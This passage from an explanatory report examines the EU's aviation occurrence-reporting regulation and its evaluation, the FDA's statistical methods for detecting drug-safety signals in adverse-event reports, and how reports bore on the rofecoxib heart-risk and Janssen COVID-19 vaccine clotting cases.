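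The ban on government proceedings also applies only "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a country whose law requires prosecutors to act on a suspected crime can still bring charges. The rule on evidence doesn't cover criminal or civil trials unless a country chooses to extend it. Injured passengers keep any right to sue that national law gives them.

An air traffic controller whose error injured someone must report it within 72 hours, but the risk of prosecution depends largely on the country. To reduce this risk, the regulation calls for safety authorities and courts to agree in advance on how to handle reports. Only seven countries had such an arrangement when the European Commission evaluated the law. The evaluators attributed this to a lack of guidance and resources, and described the arrangements as optional, though the regulation says that countries "shall ensure"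 this cooperation.

Each country must also designate a body to which staff can complain if their employer punishes them for reporting. Eleven countries had not done so, and the Commission opened legal proceedings against them. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had such a body. Participants also described a few cases in which employers seemed to have broken the rules. However, the evaluators found no sign that anyone had used data from the repository for purposes other than safety.

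The regulation's preamble also covers the officials who read the reports. An accident can make an earlier report look like an obvious warning, and these officials may fear prosecution for having missed it. The preamble urges countries not to take action against them if their decision was reasonable given the information they had.

### What the Commission's evaluation found

The evaluation covers 2015 to 2019 and draws on a survey, 39 interviews, three workshops and data from the repository. Its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise, because the Commission was judging a law it had proposed and authorities submitted 34 of the 99 survey responses, more than any other group.

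Annual reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, and the repository grew from 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 five years later. To test whether traffic alone explained the increase, consultants projected the earlier trend forward, allowing for the growth in flights. Actual reporting exceeded the projection, which is decent evidence that the regulation increased reporting.

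Reports also became about 10% more complete. The consultants measured this by how often staff had filled in each mandatory field. This measure doesn't show whether the entries were correct, and it may count a field marked "unknown" as complete.

It is unclear how many occurrences still go unreported. Of 71 people who answered the question, 45 believed the system collected all dangerous occurrences, and 41 thought it gave a complete picture of the risks. Authorities were more confident than the industry, whose representatives said some occurrences never reached the system. The industry's doubts deserve more weight because it files most of the reports.

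Reporting practice also varies between countries and companies. Some organizations had to build a reporting system from nothing and sent in fewer reports than those that already had one. Others had no voluntary system at all. At a workshop for national authorities, 14 of 39 participants said their country's database did not separate voluntary from mandatory reports. The yearly cost of the work ranged from about €50,000 in some countries to more than €400,000 in others. Ranking countries by report counts would therefore be misleading. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), which draws partly on data from its member countries, does not guarantee that its occurrence data are accurate or complete.

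An authority would sometimes upload a report about an event in another country without telling that country, which then never learned that the report existed. The evaluators expected ECCAIRS 2 to help with this.

The most serious weakness was analysis, which the law was meant to add. The evaluators saw no improvement in analysis and follow-up, and found that national authorities lacked the staff and expertise for this work. Authorities said that collecting and processing reports left them little time to study them. Similarly, of the €700,000 that the regulation added to EASA's yearly costs, 63% went to collecting and processing reports and 16% to analyzing and sharing them.

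In one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after an authority received it. Fewer than half of the participants had taken preventive or corrective action based on their own analyses, but almost all used the analyses in other ways, such as for training.

Analysis at the European level worked better. EASA and national analysts meet twice a year to combine data from different countries, and their findings contribute to a yearly safety plan for European aviation. Researchers also use the data, for example in EASA's *Analysis of recent runway incursions and of loss of situational awareness*.

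The evaluators estimated the benefits at 1.14 times the costs. This margin is thin, because the costs would exceed the benefits if the true benefits were 13% lower than estimated. The evaluators also reported that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. They credited the regulation with part of the drop but said they could not measure how much.

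Even this cautious claim is hard to support, because the evaluators saw no improvement in how national authorities analyzed reports and followed up on them. Most companies had a process for analyzing occurrences before 2015, because other European safety rules required one. The regulation may have made the biggest difference in businesses such as ground handling, where some companies had no such process until it took effect.

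## How the FDA finds signals in drug reports

European aviation authorities struggle to analyze almost 300,000 reports a year. The FDA receives about 6 million, by its own count of March 2026, a total that includes vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics and animal products as well as drugs. Its staff can't study them all closely. They read some reports as they arrive, use statistics to find drugs with unexpectedly many reports of a particular event, and then go back to the narratives in those reports.

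### From the patient to the database

Suppose a patient develops liver failure while taking a new arthritis drug. The patient or a doctor can report this to the FDA or tell the manufacturer, which must pass it on. The manufacturer has 15 days to do so if the event is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it. An event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital, disables them or causes a birth defect. Some other events that doctors consider medically important also count. Manufacturers send most other reports in periodic batches.

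According to an FDA presentation, staff entered into the database every report from the public, every serious report from companies, and companies' non-serious reports about newer products. Leaving out companies' non-serious reports about older drugs saves work, but it also makes reports on older drugs look more serious on average than reports on newer ones.

Each event then needs a code from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a vocabulary that drug regulators and companies use worldwide. The lowest of its five levels contains phrases close to what people write, such as "feeling queasy". Each phrase belongs to a "preferred term", in this case "nausea", and preferred terms belong to increasingly broad groups, up to 27 classes such as gastrointestinal disorders.

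Analysts usually count preferred terms, which are so narrow that reports of a single syndrome can be spread across several of them. One doctor may report a patient's involuntary movements as dystonia and another as dyskinesia. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) uses 545 entries to define 38 events, or about 14 terms for each. Analysts who search for more terms to find the cases that a single term misses will also collect unrelated reports.

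The name of the drug can be unreliable too. The FDA (2024) warns in a guide for its reviewers that patients who took a generic drug often report the brand name they know. A fault in one company's tablets may therefore be attributed to another company. Reviewers can ask the reporter or the manufacturer for missing details, test results or an autopsy report.

Until March 11, 2026, the FDA collected drug reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, found 18,281,897 reports in FAERS from mid-2009 to September 2025, after duplicates were removed. The FDA has since moved the data to the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year. The agency expects to save $120 million over five years.

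AEMS publishes reports in real time, rather than quarterly as the older systems did. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, points out that it is unclear how anyone will check reports that quickly.

Outsiders also see less than the FDA's reviewers do. When the FDA wrote its 2024 guide, the public dashboard left out the reports' narratives, so a researcher could use it to count reports of liver failure but not to learn how soon the failure began or what else the patient was taking.

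### Which reports reviewers look at first

The FDA's guide sets a schedule based mainly on how long a product has been on the market. "Data mining" here means running statistics over all the reports in the database to find unusual combinations of drug and event.

| Products | New reports | Data mining |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs and biological products, for three years after approval | Weekly | When the company's periodic safety report arrives |
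| Homeopathic products and drugs that pharmacies mix themselves | Weekly | None scheduled |
| Older drugs, non-prescription drugs and everything else | Weekly, but only for "events of interest" | At least yearly |

An event of interest is one that reviewers have decided to watch for, perhaps because related drugs cause it. In any product's reports, they also look for unexpected deaths, serious events that the label doesn't mention, and conditions that rarely occur unless a drug causes them, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. If an older drug causes a reaction that nobody is watching for, the FDA may not notice it until the yearly data mining.

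This schedule replaced a more rigid one. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to screen the database every two weeks and to write a summary of each new drug's reports. The summary was due 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. The FDA concluded that the summaries largely repeated what its routine surveillance already covered, and many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. Congress dropped both requirements in 2016. The FDA's complaint is believable because drug problems don't appear on a fixed schedule, though the agency also had an interest in reducing its work.

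### The two-by-two table

Disproportionality analysis starts by sorting every report in the database by whether it names the drug and whether it names the event. Suppose the database holds 1,000,000 reports, and 1,000 of them name the drug. Of those 1,000 reports, 20 also name the event. Of the other 999,000 reports, 1,998 name the event.

| | Event named | Event not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
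| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,998 | d = 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,018 | 997,982 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares two shares. The event appears in 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%, and in 0.2% of the reports about all other drugs:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) ÷ (c / (c + d)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds where the PRR uses shares. For this drug, the odds that a report names the event are 20 to 980. For the other drugs, they are 1,998 to 997,002:

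ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c) ≈ 10.2

The two ratios are close because the event is rare in both rows, so b is nearly the total number of reports for the drug and d is nearly the total for all other drugs.

Either ratio could be high by chance, so analysts calculate an interval around it. For the odds ratio, they work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d. Here that is about 0.227. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert back from logarithms:

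95% interval = exp(ln 10.18 ± 1.96 × 0.227) ≈ 6.5 to 15.9

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 reports in the first cell. Their contribution, 1/20, makes up 97% of the sum under the square root. A database ten times as large would barely narrow the interval unless it also held more reports of this event with this drug.

The information component (IC) starts from a different question: how many reports would name both the drug and the event if the two had nothing to do with each other? The drug accounts for 1,000 of the million reports, so it should get one in a thousand of the 2,018 reports that name the event:

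expected = (a + b) × (a + c) / N = 1,000 × 2,018 / 1,000,000 ≈ 2.0

There were 20 reports, about 9.9 times the expected number. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 3.3. A value of 0 means the drug has exactly the expected number of reports, and each additional point doubles the ratio.

### Why the FDA shrinks small counts

These ratios become unreliable when the expected number of reports is small. If a rarely used drug has 50 reports in the same database and an event has 2,000, the expected number of reports that name both is 0.1. A single report naming both would give a ratio of 10, about the same as in the larger example, but could easily be a coincidence. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of preferred terms contains a huge number of such pairs, so coincidences would crowd the top of any ranking by ratio.

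The FDA's main algorithm in FAERS, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, deals with this by pulling uncertain ratios toward 1, the value for no association. It treats the number of reports for a pair as random, with an average of λ × E, where E is the expected number and λ is the true ratio the analyst wants to estimate. Before looking at the pair, the analyst assumes that λ probably lies near 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. The analyst then uses the reports to update this assumption.

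With a simple gamma distribution whose two parameters are both 0.5, the updated average of λ is:

(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

For the drug with 20 reports, this gives 20.5 / 2.518, or about 8.1, down a little from 9.9. For the drug with one report, it gives 1.5 / 0.6, or 2.5, down from 10. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is a common form of the information component, and it is about 3.0 for the first drug.

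The FDA's version combines two gamma distributions and estimates their shape from all the drug and event pairs in the database, which is why statisticians call the method "empirical" Bayes. The resulting score is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Its value for the example would depend on the rest of the database. Analysts usually base their decision on the score's lower limit, set so that the true ratio has a 5% chance of falling below it. With the simple distribution above, that limit is about 5.4 for the drug with 20 reports and 0.3 for the drug with one.

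*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a 2026 study of heart and blood pressure drugs, uses the usual thresholds:

| Measure | Value in the example | Threshold for a statistical flag |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | 10 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared value of at least 4 |
| Reporting odds ratio | 10.2 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
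| Information component | 3.3, or 3.0 after shrinkage | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes score | About 8 with the simple distribution | Lower limit above 2 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. In the example it is about 161, and the drug easily passes all four tests.

Shrinkage can hide a real and dangerous reaction, because the first few reports of one look just like a coincidence. The FDA's guide therefore lets reviewers use a lower threshold for serious events and for products with a short safety record. It also warns them that an unremarkable score does not rule out a problem.

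Many published studies count a result as a signal only if it passes all four tests. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because all four measures are calculated from the same four cells, and an error in those cells affects them all. Some papers even leave out the shrinkage. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* requires all four to agree, but the formula it prints for the empirical Bayes score is the observed number divided by the expected number.

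PROTECT, a European research project, found that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of measure. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the project advised regulators to choose whichever measure is easiest to use and interpret, and to set the threshold based on how early they want to detect problems and how many false leads they can investigate.

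### Tests against known drug effects

To test how well these methods work, researchers need well-established drug effects and pairs of drugs and events that are almost certainly unrelated. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used a standard set of 165 real effects and 234 false ones. The set covers 181 drugs and four events: heart attack, bleeding in the upper digestive tract, acute liver injury and acute kidney injury. The study looked for all of these pairs in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which held more than 21 million reports.

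The basic odds ratio analysis missed 59 of the 165 real effects and flagged 17 of the 234 false ones, for a sensitivity of 64% and a false alarm rate of 7%. The information component performed almost identically, with 60 missed and 16 false alarms. Six variations on the odds ratio analysis showed that the selection of reports made far more difference than the choice between these two statistics.

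| Reports in the analysis | Real effects missed (of 165) | False effects flagged (of 234) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that name the drug as a suspect | 59 | 17 |
| Only those from the United States | 60 | 16 |
| Only those from doctors and pharmacists | 71 | 14 |
| Only serious cases | 73 | 13 |
| Only drugs for similar conditions | 86 | 39 |
| Only the first five years after the drug's approval | 99 | 8 |
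| All reports that name the drug, even if the reporter did not suspect it | 40 | 88 |

The analysis of the first five years, which comes closest to a regulator's position when a drug is new, missed 60% of the real effects. About half of the pairs had too few reports to calculate an odds ratio.

Khouri and colleagues write that almost 60% of the pairs were positive in some of the seven analyses and negative in others. This is an upper limit. All seven analyses flagged 37 of the real effects and none flagged 125 of the false ones, which leaves 237 pairs, or 59%, but those include any real effects that every analysis missed. Even if the share is somewhat lower, a researcher who wants a particular answer could often get it by choosing among the analyses. The disagreement can also help distinguish real effects from false ones, because the median real effect was positive in five of the seven analyses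 and the median false one was positive in none.

In this test, 86% of the flags from the basic analysis were correct, but the share would be much lower in practice. Real effects made up 41% of the test set, and they are much rarer among all the pairs in a database. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are real effects. At the same error rates, the analysis would flag about 64 real effects and 719 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct, and a person would have to work out which ones.

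Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data*, got better results from FAERS, with a sensitivity of 77% and a false alarm rate of 2% across ten events. Those figures came from data for all years, including reports that arrived after regulators had warned about the drugs. Doctors who have read a warning are more likely to recognize and report the reaction, so the later data can make a method look better at discovering effects than it was. Performance did change when Patadia and colleagues used only data from before the first regulatory action.

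Harpaz and colleagues took effects that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 and removed those that older labels already mentioned or that would be hard to test. This left 62 newly recognized effects. They then tested how well the FDA's algorithm could have distinguished these from 75 control pairs in earlier years. They measured the probability that the algorithm scores a real effect higher than a false one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

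The probability was 0.81 with data up to the third quarter of 2013, 0.77 with data up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with data up to the end of 2007, more than five years before the label changes. The median score of the real effects never rose above 1.68, so a threshold of 2 for the lower limit would have missed at least half of them at any point.

Even these results may somewhat overstate how well the algorithm works, because reports to the FDA were part of the evidence for the label changes. Effects that produced few reports were therefore less likely to be included in the test. William DuMouchel, who co-wrote the study, had also designed the algorithm.

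Performance depends heavily on the event. *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, which proposes a modified method, gives the standard FDA algorithm 0.69 on the same scale for acute kidney failure but only 0.58 for heart attacks. Heart attacks are common even among people who take no drugs, so additional ones caused by a drug are harder to detect. Detection also improves with more reports. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, the odds ratio detected 60% of known slow-developing reactions with at least five reports and 74% of those with at least 15.

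### Masking and confounding by indication

A drug's score depends on what people report about every other drug. If one of those drugs is well known for causing an event, its reports raise the event's background rate and can hide a signal for the same event in other drugs, an effect analysts call masking.

Suppose another drug has 1,000 reports, 3 of which name an event, and 1,998 of the other 999,000 reports also name it. The shares are 0.3% and 0.2%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 1.5, which is below the threshold. Now suppose 1,500 of those 1,998 reports are about one well-known drug, which has 10,000 reports in all. Excluding that drug's reports lowers the background share to 498 in 989,000, or about 0.05%. The ratio rises to about 6, and the drug being tested passes with the same three reports.

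Analysts can check for masking by repeating the calculation with a different comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* first compared drugs for attention deficit disorder with one another, but methylphenidate alone accounted for 51.3% of the reports. It then compared methylphenidate with all drugs that children take and still found no strong signal, so masking probably does not explain the first result. It also cites earlier evidence that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

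Confounding by indication occurs when the disease a drug treats causes the event reported for the drug. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people. If heart attacks make up 4% of the reports about diabetes drugs and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, each diabetes drug will have a ratio of about 4, even if none of them harms the heart.

One remedy is to compare diabetes drugs only with each other, which would bring the ratio down to 1. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* uses this approach and leaves out all reports about patients without that cancer. But similar drugs often cause similar reactions, and the comparison hides a harm they all share. In the test by Khouri and colleagues, restricting the comparison to drugs for similar conditions missed 27 more real effects than the basic analysis and more than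 doubled the false alarms. This restriction works better as a second check on a particular suspicion than as the standard way to screen a database.

### Why the ratios do not measure risk

A proportional reporting ratio compares shares of reports, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the event ten times as likely. The share of a drug's reports that mention an event depends on what else people report about the drug. In the worked example, suppose a television programme prompts 1,000 more people to report headaches from the drug. The event now appears in 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5, although nothing has changed for the patients who had the event.

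A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction might not stand out, because each reaction would keep its usual share of the drug's reports. For the same reason, a drug with a higher ratio is not necessarily more dangerous than one with a lower ratio, and uneven underreporting distorts the comparison further.

The FDA's public data and free software make these ratios easy to calculate, and the number of published studies has grown quickly. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticizes several of these studies for "spin" because they present a ratio as proof that a drug caused an event, as an estimate of how often the event occurs, or as a way to rank the risks of different drugs. Patients who read such a claim may stop taking a drug they need.

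One response is READUS-PV, a guideline on what these studies should disclose. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on its contents through repeated rounds of voting. The guideline has 14 items for the article and four for the abstract. Some researchers, including those who studied the diabetes and weight-loss drugs, already publish completed checklists with their papers.

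READUS-PV covers only how to describe an analysis, so a researcher could follow it and still use a poor comparison group, although readers would be more likely to notice. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that nobody has shown that the guideline reduces false positives, and suggests testing it on published studies. Khouri and colleagues want researchers to publish their plans before they see the results and to show several analyses instead of one. These steps would address selective use of results more directly than a checklist completed at the end.

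### From a signal to a label change

When reviewers consider a signal worth pursuing, they pass it to a team that may include doctors, pharmacologists and epidemiologists. The team ranks the signal against others by how serious the event is and how many people it could affect. It then writes a case definition, which is a fixed set of symptoms and test results, and searches the database and the medical literature for matching reports. Reviewers judge whether the drug is a plausible cause in each report and assemble the convincing reports into a "case series".

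Next, the team looks for information that the reports lack. It can buy prescription data and divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions. The FDA calls the result a reporting ratio and warns that it is not a true rate, because events are underreported and the prescription figures are estimates. For stronger evidence, the team can use clinical trials or Sentinel, a network of insurance claims and health records in which the FDA can compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't.

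Clinical trials sometimes contradict the reports. FDA reviewers once found an unexpectedly large number of reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for high cholesterol. The agency then collected data from 41 long-term trials. Nine of about 64,000 patients on statins had developed ALS, compared with 10 of about 56,000 on a placebo, so the trials gave no sign that statins cause the disease. Trials can settle a question like this only if enough people have taken part, and trials of new drugs often include too few to detect rare reactions.

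The law also requires the FDA to publish a list of potential signals every quarter. Listing a drug means that the agency has started evaluating it, not that the drug is to blame, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* emphasizes. The list for January to March 2026 has 20 entries. They include seizures in babies who received Beyfortus, an antibody against a respiratory virus, and fluid around the lungs in patients taking valproate, an epilepsy drug sold for decades.

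By June 4, 2026, the FDA had closed two of the 20 cases without action, including the one on seizures, and was still evaluating the other 18. The list shows that the FDA has a concern about a drug, but it gives no report counts, scores or reasons, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

If the evidence holds up, the usual remedy is a label change, which the FDA can require. The agency can also warn the public, order the company to run a study, restrict who may prescribe the drug or, in the worst case, take it off the market. A new entry on the label requires "reasonable evidence" that the drug causes the event, not proof. The FDA's internal investigation can begin up to two years before the label changes, according to Harpaz and colleagues.

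About two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009, such as withdrawals and its most prominent warnings, relied on spontaneous reports, according to a review cited in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. That figure does not distinguish problems found through statistics from those found because a reviewer read a worrying report. Under the FDA's guide, one well-documented case can be enough, without a ratio, to link a drug to a rare condition that drugs usually cause.

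## What reports revealed about rofecoxib and the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine

When a condition is common, even thousands of reports may not show whether a drug causes it. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its older users would have had anyway. By contrast, Johnson & Johnson's Janssen COVID-19 vaccine caused a clotting disorder so unusual that US health agencies recommended halting its use after six reports.

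### How trials exposed rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999, when it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate that about 5,000 patients had taken it by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.*, 2004). David Graham, who worked in the FDA's drug safety office, disagreed, telling the same hearing that one early trial had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004).

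The manufacturer, Merck, then tested whether rofecoxib avoided stomach damage in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Participants took either a high dose of rofecoxib, 50 mg a day, or an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018), 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group had heart attacks. That is roughly 20 people on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

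Merck explained VIGOR's cardiovascular results by saying that naproxen protects the heart. The trial could not test this because it had no placebo group. Kweder pointed out that arthritis patients without a painkiller would have suffered and left the trial. The FDA received the results in June 2000 and added them to rofecoxib's label in April 2002.

A placebo trial that Merck had designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps eventually answered the question. The trial, APPROVe, gave 2,587 people with a history of polyps either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo. An FDA memo, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), put the risk of serious cardiovascular events on rofecoxib at about twice the risk on placebo. The difference between the groups began to appear only after about 18 months. Two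 long placebo trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease had found no significant difference, so even long trials could miss the effect.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004. More than 80 million people had taken it.

### What the heart attack reports showed

Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of FAERS reports on rofecoxib, starting with the earliest reports in 1999. Each was reported about 18 times as often as expected from the rest of the database.

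That ratio is hard to interpret. Before a journal published VIGOR in November 2000, most of the reports came from doctors. Afterwards the doctors' reports held steady while lawyers' reports grew substantially, so the ratio partly reflects litigation. People with arthritis also tend to be older than other patients and have more heart attacks whatever they take. Reports about celecoxib, a rival drug, followed much the same pattern until December 2004, and its heart attack reports also rose and fell with reports from lawyers. The FDA could have learned little about which drug was safer by comparing the two sets of reports.

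Patadia and colleagues, by contrast, found that rofecoxib did not cross the usual threshold for heart attacks in VigiBase until the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. But they searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms, and left out plain "myocardial infarction", which many reporters would have used. The signal may well have appeared earlier under that term.

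Their data are more useful for studying how publicity affects reporting. Of the 2,422 reports they found, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. This is unsurprising, since patients stopped taking the drug once it was withdrawn. More importantly, the largest waves of reports entered the database in 2006 and 2008, two to four years after the last patients should have stopped.

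A hypothetical example shows why the reports could not establish whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. Suppose a million people take a drug, and 10,000 of them would have a heart attack each year without it. The drug raises the risk by half, so 15,000 have one. If doctors report 1% of heart attacks, the regulator receives 150 reports instead of the 100 it would receive for a harmless drug. But it would also receive 150 reports for a harmless drug if doctors had read about the controversy and reported 1.5% of heart attacks. Reading the narratives doesn't help much, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other.

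### The study by Graham and colleagues

After VIGOR, Graham began working with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California, to study heart risk using its patients' records. Among patients who had used this family of painkillers, the team compared those who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with similar patients who had not. The study took nearly three years and appeared as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). Graham testified that, compared with celecoxib, rofecoxib raised the risk 3.7-fold at the high dose and 1.5-fold at the lower dose.

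Records like Kaiser's show who took which drug and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. They are weaker at separating a drug's effect from the effects of smoking, blood pressure and aspirin use. According to Jenkins and Seligman, most such studies of rofecoxib and related drugs found a relative risk between 0.8 and 1.5. The FDA's advisers generally agreed that these studies could not definitively establish a modest increase in risk, except perhaps for the 50 mg dose.

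Graham also estimated that rofecoxib had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States based on the Kaiser results, or 88,000 to 139,000 based on the risks in Merck's own trials. Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" because they came from a calculation, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Nobody could name the victims, but that is true of any drug that makes a common disease somewhat more common. A better objection is that if the risk took 18 months to appear, as in APPROVe, applying it to people who took the drug for a few weeks would inflate the total.

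### Six reports about the Janssen vaccine

Americans began receiving the Janssen vaccine in early March 2021. Doctors, manufacturers and the public could report problems to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and which AEMS is now replacing. The vaccine's emergency authorization required health care providers to report serious events.

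By April 12, 2021, VAERS held six reports of women aged 18 to 48 who had both a blood clot in the veins that drain the brain and very few platelets. Platelets help blood clot, so a clot in someone with so few of them is unusual. Symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one woman had died. Shimabukuro (2021) described the cases to the CDC's vaccine advisers in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*.

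VAERS staff try to obtain the medical records behind every serious report, and in these cases the records showed another unusual feature. Doctors had tested five of the women for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release, and all five tested positive. Such antibodies are typical of a rare reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, but none of the women was known to have taken heparin before she fell ill. European doctors had already described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

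Heparin is also a standard treatment for clots, and doctors had given it to four of the six women. It might worsen this disorder, so hospitals needed a warning quickly. On April 13 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing vaccination.

### Comparing observed with expected cases

A few people develop clots in these veins every year without any vaccine. To find out whether six was too many, Shimabukuro compared the observed number with the number to expect by coincidence:

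expected = doses × background rate per year × share of a year observed

Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses over 41 days, so on average they had been at risk for about half that time, or 5.6% of a year. At a background rate of 1 per 100,000 women a year, the expected number of cases is 1,402,712 × 0.00001 × 0.056, or about 0.79. Estimates of the background rate vary, so Shimabukuro tried several. The last row below uses a rate that Johnson & Johnson presented for women aged 18 to 34, according to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021).

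| Background rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 |
| 2.64 | 2.08 | 2.9 |

This analysis was "relatively crude", as Shimabukuro said. At least one of the six women was 18, outside the age group. More seriously, analysts chose to test young women after seeing that the cases were young women, which inflates the ratio. Across all 6.86 million doses, a background rate of 1 per 100,000 would produce 3.9 clots of this kind, so six would not be unusual.

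The cases were remarkable because the patients also had low platelets. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of Finland's national health registers, found sinus thrombosis together with low platelets in only 0.18 people per million in any 28 days. At that rate, about 0.9 cases would be expected after the 6.86 million doses, and the probability of six or more by chance would be about 1 in 3,000. Underreporting strengthens this evidence, because any unreported cases would make the excess larger.

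The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines provided a second comparison. After 182.6 million doses, VAERS contained three reports of clots in these veins, all with normal platelet counts. About 100 cases would be expected by chance over a similar period, so doctors were evidently not reporting most ordinary clots. News of the AstraZeneca cases may have made doctors more alert to clots after a Janssen dose, but it could not have caused the antibodies.

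A few reports were enough because the disorder was easy to recognize and very rare without the vaccine, and because the CDC knew how many doses people had received. The heart attacks after rofecoxib met neither of the first two conditions, though the drug harmed a far larger share of its users. APPROVe implied about 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients, while the vaccine's eventual count was about 4 cases per million doses. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends using health records to study events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks and cancers.

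VAERS had the same difficulty with other reports about the Janssen vaccine. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, counted 13,725 reports by April 21, including 88 deaths. Reviewers had death certificates for only 12 of the deaths. In 34 cases they knew only that the person had been found dead, and another 23 looked like heart disease. They saw no link to the vaccine except in three deaths from the clotting disorder, but with so little information they could hardly have recognized a small increase in heart deaths.

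### What the review decided

The pause gave the CDC and the FDA ten days to look for more cases. Their doctors checked each report against the medical records, with help from blood specialists. By April 21 they had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the rate as 7.0 per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 among older women.

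The CDC's advisers weighed these cases against the COVID-19 that the vaccine would prevent in a month:

| Per million doses | Women 18–49 | Women 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 |

If one in five patients with the disorder died, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. The margin is narrow for the younger women, and the comparison favours the vaccine because the alternative is no vaccination, although most of these women could have had a Pfizer or Moderna dose.

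On April 23 the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four who voted no wanted stronger language for women under 50. In the CDC's model, limiting the vaccine to people over 50 reduced the expected clotting cases over six months from 26 to 2, but it also reduced the number of deaths prevented from 586–1,435 to 54–257. Local health departments were also using the single-dose vaccine for homeless and homebound people who were hard to reach twice.

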